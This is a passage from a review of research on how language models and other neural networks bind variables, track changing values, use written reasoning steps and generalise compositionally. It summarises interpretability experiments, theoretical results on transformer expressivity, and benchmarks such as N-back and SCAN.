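A strict bottleneck discards information that many tasks need. Knowing which names in a sentence are the same does not tell us who saw Bill, so a network must also be able to retrieve the name itself. People don't reason purely about relations either, since the subject matter of a problem affects how well they reason about it. The 2020 paper had already suggested encouraging the separation during training instead of building it into the architecture, and the review similarly proposes a graded bottleneck that lets some information about the objects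 through.

The main argument for the bottleneck is that it helps a network learn from few examples. Large language models lack this bottleneck, and the review notes that they can solve various analogy problems as well as college students. However, they are trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

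## How do trained language models keep track of variables?

A large language model is a transformer trained to predict the next piece of ordinary text, without the special parts of the Emergent Symbol Binding Network or the Abstractor. Yet it can read "Ann loves pie" and then answer "Who loves pie?" The pairing of Ann with pie is new to the model, so its activations must hold it.

Researchers often find patterns inside a network that look like symbols. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that unless changing such a pattern also changes the network's behaviour, a sceptic can dismiss it as a by-product that the network never uses. In Pavlick's assessment, several studies had shown this effect for concepts and grammatical roles, but there was no such evidence yet for variable binding.

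### Binding identifiers

The first evidence came a few months later, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). The researchers gave a LLaMA model short texts about where people live. One text put Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the researchers asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches the same tag, called a binding identifier, to a name and its country, so that Alice and France share one tag and Bob and Thailand share another. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

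On this account, the activation at a country's position is a sum, f(country) + b(k), where f depends only on the country and b(k) is the tag vector for pair number k. Activations at names have the same form, with their own set of tag vectors. Because each word has its own position in the text, each sum only has to combine one word with one tag.

If this is right, replacing the activation at "France" with the activation from the same place in another text, say at "Peru", should make the model place Alice in Peru without changing where it places Bob, and it did. The researchers kept the activations at all later words fixed, so those could not adjust to the change. They also moved the two names' activations past each other by altering the code that marks each word's position. The answers hardly changed, so the model does not simply pair each name with the nearest country.

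The most direct test changed only the tags. The researchers averaged the activation at the second country over many texts and subtracted the same average for the first. Averaging cancels the differences between particular countries, which leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the tags without changing the countries.

| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
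|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the right answers because the tags for Alice and France match again. Accuracy stayed at 97% or higher when random vectors replaced the tag differences, so general damage to the activations does not explain the collapse in the middle rows.

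Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and identifiers from one task also worked in others. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism, which the researchers call direct binding.

### One prompt, head by head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how the model Llama3-70B works out a rule and then applies it. They used the ABA and ABB patterns from the tests of the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, with words and word fragments that they drew at random from the model's vocabulary. A prompt has two complete rows and an unfinished one:

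- lamp ^ river ^ lamp
- coin ^ goat ^ coin
- drum ^ fern ^

The rule is ABA, so the next word should be "drum". The model got 95% of such prompts right. Three groups of attention heads, the parallel lookups within an attention layer, carry out most of the computation.

**Symbol abstraction heads** act in the early layers. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" and retrieve mainly its position in the row, with very little about the word itself. This gives the second "lamp" a label that amounts to "same as the first item", or A. The second "coin" gets the same label. If the row were "lamp, river, river", the heads would attend to the second item, and the label would be B.

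**Symbolic induction heads** act in the middle layers, at the final separator, where the model has to continue the text. They attend to the last item of each complete row and copy its label to the final separator. The separator then encodes the prediction that an A comes next, but not which word it will be.

**Retrieval heads**, in later layers, also act at the final separator. They attend to the item in the unfinished row that fills role A and copy it, which gives "drum". This is indirection, because the label serves as a pointer to the word.

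To separate labels from words, the researchers compared prompts with rows such as "lamp, river, lamp" and "river, lamp, lamp". Both rows end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. The answer should move from "drum" towards "fern" if the output encodes the label, and stay the same if it encodes only the word "lamp". The answer moved towards "fern" for a small set of early heads at the end of each complete row, and for a set of middle-layer heads at the final separator. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished row.

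They then switched off the highest-scoring heads of each type, one after another, and the probability of the correct answer fell quickly to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which find the last occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Across all heads, scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with scores for producing "function vectors", which earlier research had identified as internal summaries of the task a prompt demonstrates.

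The labels are not completely abstract. Outputs of the first two groups resembled each other mainly when the labels matched, but also somewhat when the words matched. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The study covers one model and two rules, and the patching experiments used 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

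### Position, name and pointer

Tags in a text with two people number the pairs in order of appearance. Several later studies therefore concluded that models retrieve by order: the question leads to "second pair", and "second pair" leads to the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on texts with up to 20 groups of names and things, using a pair of texts that gives each possible mechanism a different answer. In this example, each text lists four people with the food or drink that each one loves, and then asks about one of them:

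| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the counterfactual into the run on the original, just before the layers that fetch the answer.

| What the copied activation contains | Answer in the original text |
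|---|---|
| The position "second pair" (positional) | jam |
| The name Ann (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, and many of its other answers were items from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave a more precise signal there. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

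The reflexive mechanism exists because a language model's attention only reaches earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold information about Tim, but the position of "Tim" cannot hold information about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It first obtains a pointer to the name and then follows it.

To test whether this "pointer" was simply the answer itself, the researchers used counterfactual texts whose answer, such as "cod", was missing from the original. Copying the activation did not make the model answer "cod", but copying the activation at the next layer did. The earlier activation seems to have held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original text.

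Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula. It scores each group using a bell curve centered on the position given by the positional mechanism, then adds a bonus for the group that the lexical mechanism picks and another for the one that the reflexive mechanism picks. They fitted this formula to Gemma's answers after thousands of such interventions. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, the formula reached 0.95. Position alone reached 0.44, which is worse than treating all 20 groups as equally likely (0.50). Causal abstraction requires this kind of match between interventions on a simple model and on a network.

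These results are consistent with the earlier finding that moving the activations made little difference. Feng and Steinhardt changed the words' apparent positions, but each word kept its tag, which can still record which pair came first. In a list of 20, though, the tags become hard to tell apart. This makes them less reliable than the memory addresses a program uses, so models also use other ways to find the same item.

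### When objects change boxes

Variables in a program can also change value. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with texts that list the contents of seven boxes, give instructions that change them, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with a question about what one box contains. A programmer would keep a record of all the boxes and update it after every instruction.

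The researchers found no such record in CodeLlama-13B. They trained linear probes on the activation at the last token. Probes that predicted which box held each object scored below 30% on the objects in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. Successive layers also did not work through the instructions in order. The model seems to collect all the relevant mentions at once when it reaches the question.

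The model handles putting an object into a box much like the initial description, passing on positional information in the same way for both. When the jar is removed from Box 2, however, the model marks the jar as removed, whatever the box, instead of undoing the link between the two. When the researchers erased this mark at the word for the object, the model listed the object again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect.

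In the original benchmark this shortcut always works, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which it should fail, and measured how often the object wrongly disappeared:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
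| The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures of the first two types, but in only 24% (13B) and 50% (70B) of the last, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right. The failure rates are probably out of date because current models are much stronger than these two, but the finding about the mechanism is more general. The model uses the mark, which applies to any object in the same way, but the mark cannot serve as a binding because it contains no information about the box.

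### The same task, different heads

Yang and colleagues studied only one model, and another might solve the same task with different parts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models of similar size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token. One task was to continue texts such as "Ann lives in Paris. Bill lives in Rome. Ann lives in". In each model, Xu switched off the five heads whose attention best matched the expected pattern, from the end of the text to the correct city. Xu also switched off the heads that mainly attend to the previous token.

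| Model | Accuracy | Without the five "binding" heads | Without the previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 points | −6 points |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 points | −32 points |
| OLMoE | 91% | −9 points | −38 points |

In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads that looked right improved performance. Four of them mainly attend to the first token of the text, and their attention to the cities was a side effect. On another task, removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but improved the accuracy of the other two models. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model relied on the same type of head to a similar degree.

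This is a good reason not to infer a mechanism from attention patterns alone, or expect the heads found in Llama to have counterparts in every model. It is weaker evidence that the models compute in different ways, because two models could both use binding identifiers but write and read them with different heads. Xu removed heads but did not exchange tags, so his experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Pythia 1B can also barely do the binding task, and Feng and Steinhardt found identifiers only in sufficiently large models.

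### What in the training produces them?

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules to test whether the architecture or the data matters more. Webb had helped design the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, whose architecture separates symbols from images.

Each prompt had one complete row and one unfinished row. The transformers, which were the size of GPT-2 small, developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer but not the other two types of head. Instead, the final position first stored the two words of the unfinished row according to their roles, A or B. Later layers then rotated these representations, depending on the rule, so that the correct word ended up in the part of the vector that determines the output.

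To test for a role variable, the researchers averaged the activation at the third word separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words, so the difference between the averages reflects only the rule. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires.

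| What varied in training | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of words that occur in only one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

The result for the number of examples is the least surprising, because networks trained on few examples also failed on new prompts, so there was no general method for the intervention to find. In the test of roles, half the words only ever appeared as A and the other half only as B. The networks still scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, so ordinary testing would not have revealed any difference, but the intervention showed that they had no usable role variable. They had learned which words go with which role. When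 the words' roles were reversed, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies still succeeded.

More training can make up for a small vocabulary. With 50 or 100 words, the networks first learned a statistical shortcut, and the flip rate rose sharply only long after accuracy had levelled off. A much smaller transformer, with about half a million parameters instead of 86 million, skipped this stage. With 50 words, its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for the larger network. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

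Changing the architecture made much less difference. The researchers altered the transformer in three ways, each of which removed a feature that might help with symbols:

- Each position in the text got its own feedforward weights.
- One matrix produced the queries, keys and values, so that nothing forced the pointer to differ from the content.
- A small network replaced the dot product that compares queries with keys.

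The flip rate was 100% for the first two and about 90% for the third. A plain multilayer perceptron, a stack of feedforward layers without attention, reached 100% in all five runs but needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

A second task used binding, with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Both the transformer and the perceptron had a flip rate of 100% when the researchers swapped the binding identifiers. The rate fell to 44% when every word appeared only as a name or only as an attribute in training.

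These results show that training on enough variety can produce a role variable without an architecture that separates symbols from content, although such an architecture helps greatly when there are only five images to learn from. But the perceptron received a short text of fixed length all at once, so the experiment does not test whether it could find a binding in a text of any length. In the Delétang benchmark, the architecture largely determined which rules a network could extend to longer inputs. The intervention shows that the perceptron has a role variable, but not how it implements one.

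### Putting lookup and addition together

Variables are useful because other operations can work on their values. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?". The model added modulo 59, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 58, as hours do on a clock.

The trained network solves this problem in steps:

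1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 17 now also carries the name b. The equals sign attends to the two things to be added, b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number that carries the name b, which is 17, and to the 19.
3. The feedforward part of the second layer receives the sum of the vectors for 17 and 19 and produces 36.

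By the third step, it no longer matters whether the problem contained "b + 19" or "17 + 19". The researchers confirmed that the input to the feedforward part was nearly the same in both cases. When they isolated this part and fed it every pair of numbers directly, it was right 99.94% of the time. It uses a method known from earlier work on modular addition, in which each unit receives a cosine wave for one number plus a cosine wave for the other. Cosine waves suit this task because they repeat, just as the numbers in modular addition wrap around.

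Because the network has one addition module for all problems, it can apply a sum it has only seen with plain numbers to variables, or the reverse. In a harder test, the researchers withheld about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training in every form, so that if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The network got 99.4% of these right. It also got 99.6% right when a variable appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never been in training.

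The parts formed one after another. The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, accuracy on problems with variables jumped as the attention pattern for lookup appeared. Around step 15,000, the network learned to handle the variable b in a position where it had never appeared during training. Exoo and colleagues show mathematically, in a simplified version, that once the addition module exists, gradient descent pushes the second layer towards matching variables. Training needed at least about a quarter of all pairs of numbers, and one two-variable problem for every five without variables. The detailed analysis covers a single run of a tiny network, with 12 variables and 59 numbers, all of which it had seen in training.

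Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a reason why lookup arrives late and suddenly. The training signal that raises attention to the right word is proportional to the attention the word already gets. Early in training, attention goes mostly to common local patterns such as punctuation. If a semicolon scores 10 points above the right variable, softmax gives the variable a weight of about 0.00005, so it gets almost no training signal. Once attention to punctuation weakens, the signal grows and the lookup forms quickly. Zhao and Du observed this sequence in a small transformer trained on artificial code. In Exoo and colleagues' network, arithmetic came first instead of punctuation, so the explanation may apply to it only in part.

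### Do these mechanisms deserve the name "symbolic"?

Binding identifiers and the three groups of heads in Llama meet Pavlick's requirement, because changing them changes the answer to the one the proposed mechanism predicts. The evidence for the lookup in "Assign and Add" is weaker, because Exoo and colleagues inferred the lookup from the network's attention patterns and weights, without changing a binding and checking whether the sum changed with it.

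Researchers also dispute whether such things are real symbols or "mere implementations" of them, the role that Fodor and Pylyshyn left for networks. Pavlick considers this a distraction, because the choice between a symbolic program and its neural version matters only if they make different predictions about people, in which case experiments can decide between them.

Language models differ from symbolic programs in several ways. Llama's labels for roles carry traces of the words that fill them, which a program's labels would not. Models' positional tags become less precise in the middle of a list, so they retrieve items there less reliably than a program would. Removing a hat from Box 0 can also affect what a model predicts for Box 3, whereas a program would change only Box 0. Calling these models symbolic in the sense that a database is would therefore be misleading. "Symbol-like" fits the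 binding identifiers and the retrieval heads well, since each applies nearly the same operation whatever the value, but it does not fit removal.

Yang and colleagues see their circuit as evidence against the view that a network needs built-in symbolic machinery to reason abstractly, and Li and Webb's experiments support this conclusion. Yang and colleagues also see the circuit as support for the claim that human-like reasoning requires some kind of symbol processing. This second conclusion is harder to accept, because switching off the heads shows that Llama needs them for this task, not that every system would.

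Li and Webb's networks with fixed word roles also support Fodor and Pylyshyn's original point, because they show that being a transformer does not guarantee symbol-like processing. These networks had the same architecture as the others, learned the same two rules and scored almost as well on familiar kinds of prompts, yet they had no role variable to exchange. Ordinary text uses most words in many roles, which may be why large models acquire symbol-like processing, but Li and Webb tested only small networks on artificial data.

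## What limits the working memory of language models, and what does written memory add?

The working memory of language models is limited, even though transformers can look back at their whole input, unlike LSTMs, which have a hidden state of fixed size. Language models make more mistakes as the number of items they have to keep apart grows, and many of these mistakes resemble human ones.

### The N-back task

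Psychologists test working memory with the N-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each is the same as the letter N places earlier. If N = 2 and the letters are k, r, t, r, the last r is a match, because the letter two places earlier is also an r. In the sequence r, k, t, r, the last r is not a match, because the earlier r is three places back. Psychologists call such near misses lures, and people often mistake them for matches.

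Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave this task to 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a new sequence of 24 letters. Gong measured how strongly each model preferred "match" to "no match" at each letter and summarised the results as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their spread. A d′ of 0 means the model performed at chance.

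The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Larger models did better mainly on the easy versions. The largest reached 4.28 at N = 1 but only 1.15 at N = 6. At N = 2, the median model answered "match" to 79% of the lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches. All 15 models are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models do. They are more useful for finding out why the errors happen.

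### Finding the right letter and misusing it

One explanation is that attention is imprecise. If the letter next to the target scores 1 point lower, softmax gives it 37% as much weight as the target, so the model partly reads the wrong letter. The rival explanation is interference, where attention finds the target but the content of other recent letters gets mixed into the decision.

Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that matter most for the task, then checked where those heads attended when the model missed a true match. They attended to something other than the target on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. On about half of the misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already favoured the wrong answer. On most of the others, their output favoured the right answer but later layers did not preserve this.

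On more than 90% of the lures that a model wrongly labelled as matches, the heads attended to a neighbour of the target, usually the lure itself. This may not support the imprecision account, because these heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current letter, and in a lure trial that letter is at the lure. To avoid the error, the model needs information about how far back the letter was. A linear probe could read this distance from the model's activations almost perfectly, and it correctly identified 95% of the lures that the model had wrongly labelled as matches at N = 2. The model's answers made little use of this information.

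Gong then changed the models' computation at N = 2, 3 and 4:

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter information of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Do the same to a random set of directions of equal size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

The gain of 0.60 overstates what a model could achieve on its own, because Gong had to know which letter was the target to spare it. A simpler removal method from *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that also pointed to interference, raised d′ by only 0.11 in Gong's replication. Still, blurring the other letters cut false alarms from 20–30% to about 10% and hardly changed the rate of correct matches, so those letters were clearly hurting performance.

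The imprecision account partly holds for a transformer with a single attention layer and no residual stream. Such a network outputs a weighted average of letter vectors, and an average with fixed weights cannot show whether two letters are equal. The network therefore has to compare letters through its attention weights, where all positions compete. Gong's one-layer networks got worse as N grew, and replacing softmax with a function that doesn't make positions compete reduced the decline. But how sharply a network distinguished neighbouring positions did not predict its score, so even here imprecise location is only part of the explanation.

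In a two-layer network, the first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare it with the current letter. Gong's two-layer networks had a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N. The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, so a lack of depth does not explain their limits.

### Old values that stay in the text

When a program assigns a new value to a variable, it overwrites the old one. A transformer's input keeps every value the variable has had, so the model has to pick out the latest one each time it uses the variable.

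Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on texts that assigned a value to each of 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism", and then kept replacing the values. With three values per category, the models recalled the latest value 94% of the time. With 300 values per category, or 13,800 assignments in all, they recalled it 3% of the time. They recalled the first value much better, 96% of the time with 50 values per category and 25% with 300. In people, by contrast, new information usually disrupts old information more than old disrupts new.

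When the models got the latest value wrong, 56% of their answers were earlier values from the right category and 0.2% were invented. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size explained only 6% of the variation in recalling the latest. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the errors to how attention selects items. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost as well on latest values as on first values, so using attention probably doesn't make this weakness inevitable. *Unable to Forget* (2025) had already found that accuracy on latest values falls steadily as the logarithm of the number of competing values rises, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters.

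### Writing down the running total

A new value often depends on the old one. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on problems such as this: Leo has 15 points, Carol gives him 2, he loses 2, and then he loses 3. How many does he have? When the models had to answer with a single number, they solved 84.9% of problems with one update and 31.7% of problems with three to seven. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right.

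When the researchers told the models to think step by step and gave them room to do so, accuracy on the same problems rose to 88.0%. The written steps turn one long calculation into several short ones:

| Pass through the network | Text it needs | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, "Carol gives 2" | 17 |
| 2 | 17, "loses 2" | 15 |
| 3 | 15, "loses 3" | 12 |

Each row needs only one lookup and one addition, a combination that Exoo and colleagues found in a two-layer network. Each total then becomes part of the input for the next row, so the text carries the total forward as the hidden state would in a recurrent network.

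Part of the rise from 31.7% to 88.0% came from the single-number condition's limit of 16 tokens, which a fifth of the answers hit before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 for this reason and 60 out of 60 with a higher limit. But Falcon3-10B never hit the limit, and written steps raised its score from 20 to 60 out of 60.

Tang and colleagues suggest another reason why written steps help, based on their study of objects in boxes. The activations at a box's number record that an object has left that box, but this record weakens with each further instruction. Written steps shorten the text over which the record has to last. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

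### What can a transformer compute with and without written steps?

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a single pass allows a fixed number of dependent steps. Theorists therefore compare a pass to a circuit of logic gates whose depth doesn't grow with the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. If numerical precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, one pass can compute only what circuits in the class TC⁰ can. These constant-depth circuits have a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length, and their gates can take a majority vote among any number of inputs.

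TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. It also includes computing Leo's total, because the order of his gains and losses doesn't matter and a circuit can add them all at once. But it probably doesn't include every process in which each step depends on the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of intermediate tokens that a transformer writes before it answers. Together with results that Kolaitis and Sengupta list, their proofs give the following picture for an input of n tokens:

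| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot simulate every finite automaton |
| About log n | Still cannot tell whether a path connects two points in every directed graph |
| Proportional to n | Can simulate any finite automaton |
| Any polynomial in n | Can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Can simulate any Turing machine |

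The two negative results depend on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody had proved by August 2026. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assumed a modified normalisation step and an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions it selects. Researchers have since proved the Turing machine result for ordinary softmax attention.

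A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using text in place of a tape. At each step it writes down the machine's state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction the machine moves. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes a and moves right, writes b and moves right, then writes c and moves left. It is now at cell 1, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The transformer finds the most recent step at which the machine was at cell 1, which is the second, and reads the b written there. Old entries stay in the text, but the newest entry for each cell takes precedence.

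The proof relies on finding the latest of several entries for the same cell, and Chattaraj and Raj found that real models do this badly when there are many entries. Written steps remove the limit on depth, but interference from earlier entries can still cause errors in a long calculation.

### Testing the limit

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Sixty rotations leave the solid looking the same. The network reads a list of these rotations and must name the single rotation that has the same overall effect, which depends on their order. If the standard conjectures hold, no circuit of fixed depth does better than guessing once the list is long enough.

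Networks that wrote down the combined rotation after each item were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing would give 1.7%. Filler gives the network more positions to compute with, but no intermediate results to build on. Without written steps, networks with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, respectively. Adding layers raises this limit, but the limit doesn't grow with the length of the list.

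Large models do less in a single pass than is possible. Given a description in words, Qwen3-32B combined four rotations correctly 62% of the time with written steps and at most 3% without them. A two-layer network trained on the task can combine about eight in a single pass. These results show that the content of the steps matters for the answer, but not whether the steps truthfully explain how the model reached it.

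### Keeping memory in files and programs

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reviews research which found that much of the benefit of written steps comes from carrying out symbolic operations, and that dedicated symbolic programs do this better. A model can use such a program through its harness, the software that controls what text the model receives and runs the commands it writes.

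Many harnesses put the whole history of a task back into the prompt at every turn, so old material accumulates there. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied an alternative, the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long text in a program's memory, outside the prompt. The model writes code that cuts out pieces of the text, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and stores the replies in variables.

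Suppose the code has to count the spam in 1,000 messages. It can send them out in groups of 20, which takes 50 calls, and add up the counts that come back. With 8,000 messages, the same code makes 400 calls of 20 messages each. The whole task is longer than anything in training, but each call still receives a familiar kind of input.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. The skill also carried over to new subjects. After training on sorting questions by type, the model with the recursive harness did better at questions about spam in texts four times as long. With a harness that could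 run code but not call fresh copies of the model, the model did well when code alone could solve the task, such as following links in a graph, but struggled when it had to interpret many pieces of text.

Here the variables and loops belong to an ordinary programming language, which guarantees that every piece gets the same treatment. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of a symbol system, except that the network writes the program. This setup shows that a system containing a network can generalise compositionally, but it is weaker evidence about whether the network does so by itself.

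The network also has to learn which programs to write, and this skill was harder to transfer. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B's average score with the recursive harness only from 46.1 to 48.5. Training on artificial exercises raised it to 58.5, but the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 design those exercises around strategies that work on the same benchmarks.

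In a last experiment, the model had to solve four tasks in a row, each unlocking the next. The model trained on the artificial exercises completed all four 55.2% of the time. When it was given a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system, this fell to 47.2%. After training on examples of such handoffs, the model completed all four 77.5% of the time.

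## Do networks apply rules to new combinations, and what is still missing?

In Zhang and colleagues' recursive harness, an ordinary program ensured that every piece of text got the same treatment. To test whether a network applies a rule uniformly without such help, researchers often use small artificial languages, which let them control exactly which combinations the network sees in training.

### Learning to jump

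Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language of 13 words whose 20,910 commands translate into sequences of six actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| jump left after walk twice | WALK WALK LTURN JUMP |

Anyone who knows the words and how they combine can translate every command. Lake and Baroni trained pairs of recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on others. One network compressed the command into a vector, and the other wrote out the actions. Of the 180 designs they tried, the best overall was a two-layer LSTM, with these results:

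| Commands withheld from training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.7% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 13.8% |
| All combinations built from "turn left" | 90.0% |
| All combinations built from "jump" | 0.08% |

In the last two tests, the training data contained the withheld command many times by itself and the other verbs in every kind of combination. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the network could not. It did better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also appeared alongside other actions in the translations of commands such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump".

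The same gap appeared in the network's internal vectors, which did not group "jump" with the other verbs. The vector for "run" was close to the one for "look" (a cosine of 0.73), while the nearest vector to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15 with it.

Lake and Baroni then took the network design that had done best on this test and added a few combinations with "jump" to its training set. With 8 combinations added, the network got 38.3% of the other "jump" combinations right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule would need only one or two examples. The network had succeeded with "turn left", but its errors there looked odd. In a typical run, all 45 errors involved joining another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

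The networks were still good at recombining familiar material. After training on 4% of the commands, they reached 93% accuracy on the rest. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) warned that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was designed for. They reversed the task, training networks to turn actions into commands, and found that doing well in one direction did not guarantee doing well in the other.

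### Practice on thousands of invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept to a standard transformer and changed its training. In their method, meta-learning for compositionality, each training item is a small language-learning problem, called an episode. The network receives some worked examples and a question:

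| Examples | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |

The examples suggest that "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. "Zup" occurs only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN. The answer to "zup fep" is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. The answer to "zup kiki lug fep" is BLUE BLUE BLUE YELLOW, because "kiki" applies last and swaps "zup" with the result of "lug fep".

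Training adjusts the weights towards the right answer, then moves on to an episode in which the same words mean different things. "Zup" might now be the word for repeating colours. What the network learned about "zup" in one episode doesn't help in the next, so the only thing useful to carry over is a way of working out meanings from examples. After 100,000 episodes, each with four colour words and three function words, the researchers froze the weights. After that, the network could learn a new language only from the examples in its input.

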